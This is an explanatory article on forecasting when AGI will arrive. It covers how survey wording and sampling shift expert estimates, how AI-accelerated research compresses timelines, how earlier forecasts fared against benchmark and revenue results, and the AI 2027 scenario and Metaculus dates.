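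Wording can affect forecasts even when two questions are nearly the same. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation, since occupations are made of tasks. Yet AI Impacts' respondents expected machines to reach the occupations milestone 56 years after the tasks one. In the previous round the gap was 69 years, from 2047 to 2116. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks its definitions and the way it asked may be part of the reason. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of patients who want a human doctor, while "task" makes them think of what a machine can do.

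The form of the answer can have an even larger effect. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), describes a 2023 survey in which the institute asked about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they filled in the number in "1 in X". The institute also had to correct its account of an early question about AI progress, which had asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge events. It revised both its report and *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out that such answers aren't the same as the probabilities of the events.

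Surveys also reach different people. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts released them in September 2026, so the respondents had seen none of the agents that made programmers such as Karpathy change their minds.

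Company staff know more about unreleased models, but they also have reasons to sound optimistic. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was fairly cautious about the findings in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, and he noted METR's conclusion that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

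Among people who know the field well, the biggest disagreement is probably over how much AI will speed up AI research. Suppose AGI needs eight more years of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025:

| Assumption about the pace | Wait |
|---|---|
| It stays at the old level | 8 years |
| AI keeps it at 1.7 times the old level | 4.7 years |
| It starts at 1.7 times the old level and doubles every year | 2.1 years |

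Forecasters who agree about how much progress remains can therefore differ by a factor of four about how long it will take. The doubling is an invented assumption, and a shortage of chips, data or good ideas could prevent it. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

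People who give more weight to obstacles tend to base their forecasts on how AI performs in real work or on what they think current methods lack. Naam starts from the short tasks that agents complete reliably inside OpenAI and Google. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 19% thought current methods were enough. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is necessary can accept all of METR's measurements without expecting the trend to continue.

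### How earlier forecasts have done

Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. He found that company leaders were a little too optimistic, but that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

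| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems: Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 and was more bullish than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark: Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success: experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
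| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic: superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics: AI researchers expected this around 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, but full checking could take years |

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its own panel was substantially underestimating progress.

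Todd says some of his forecasts were wrong because he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he read percentages too literally. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score can be closer to a high score than it looks.

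Most of these misses were on tests whose answers a program or an expert can check. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on exam-like abilities, but it is much weaker evidence about when models will learn to handle the unwritten parts of an office job.

Even forecasters who expected fast progress have recently underestimated it. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi complains that many people changed their minds only when METR confirmed what the companies had been telling them for months. But Amodei may have overestimated progress in software engineering. The deadline for his forecast is January 2027, and in October OpenAI's agents still succeeded only a quarter of the time at some kinds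 of programming.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, is harder to score. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

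In February 2026 the group behind the scenario estimated that progress had reached about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, and Observer reports that the group moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. By October, Todd put the pace at 70 to 90%, citing the group's August update. The scenario put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, below Anthropic's actual $65 billion. In November the group calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate is right. But Naam finds that the scenario overestimates by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks that agents can do. These comparisons can all be accurate, because revenue, the pace of research and reliability at work don't have to advance together.

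Metaculus is unusual because its date for weakly general AI has moved later while models have kept improving. In the two years after GPT-4 came out, the forecast was around 2026 or 2027, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. One likely reason is that a single system has to pass a varied set of tests, and companies have little financial incentive to run their best models on some of them, such as exploring every room in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Models might be able to do everything the question requires well before anyone demonstrates it.

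### Who still expects to wait ten to twenty years

Ten to twenty years from December 2026 is 2036 to 2046. AI Impacts' median of 2042 for machines that are better and cheaper than people at every task falls inside this range, though respondents gave that forecast two years ago. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional medians of 2047 and 2050 fall just outside it. By the straight-line estimate used above, its experts' forecasts imply about a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2046.

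Karpathy expected useful agents to take a decade. Counted from October 2025, that decade would end just before the range begins, and he has since changed his view of coding agents. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra and the AI companies all expect their milestones sooner than that.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median answer was 2037 among the general public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. METR measured 3.1 hours in May 2026, so reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. Even at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, that would happen in early 2027, about ten years before the public's median.
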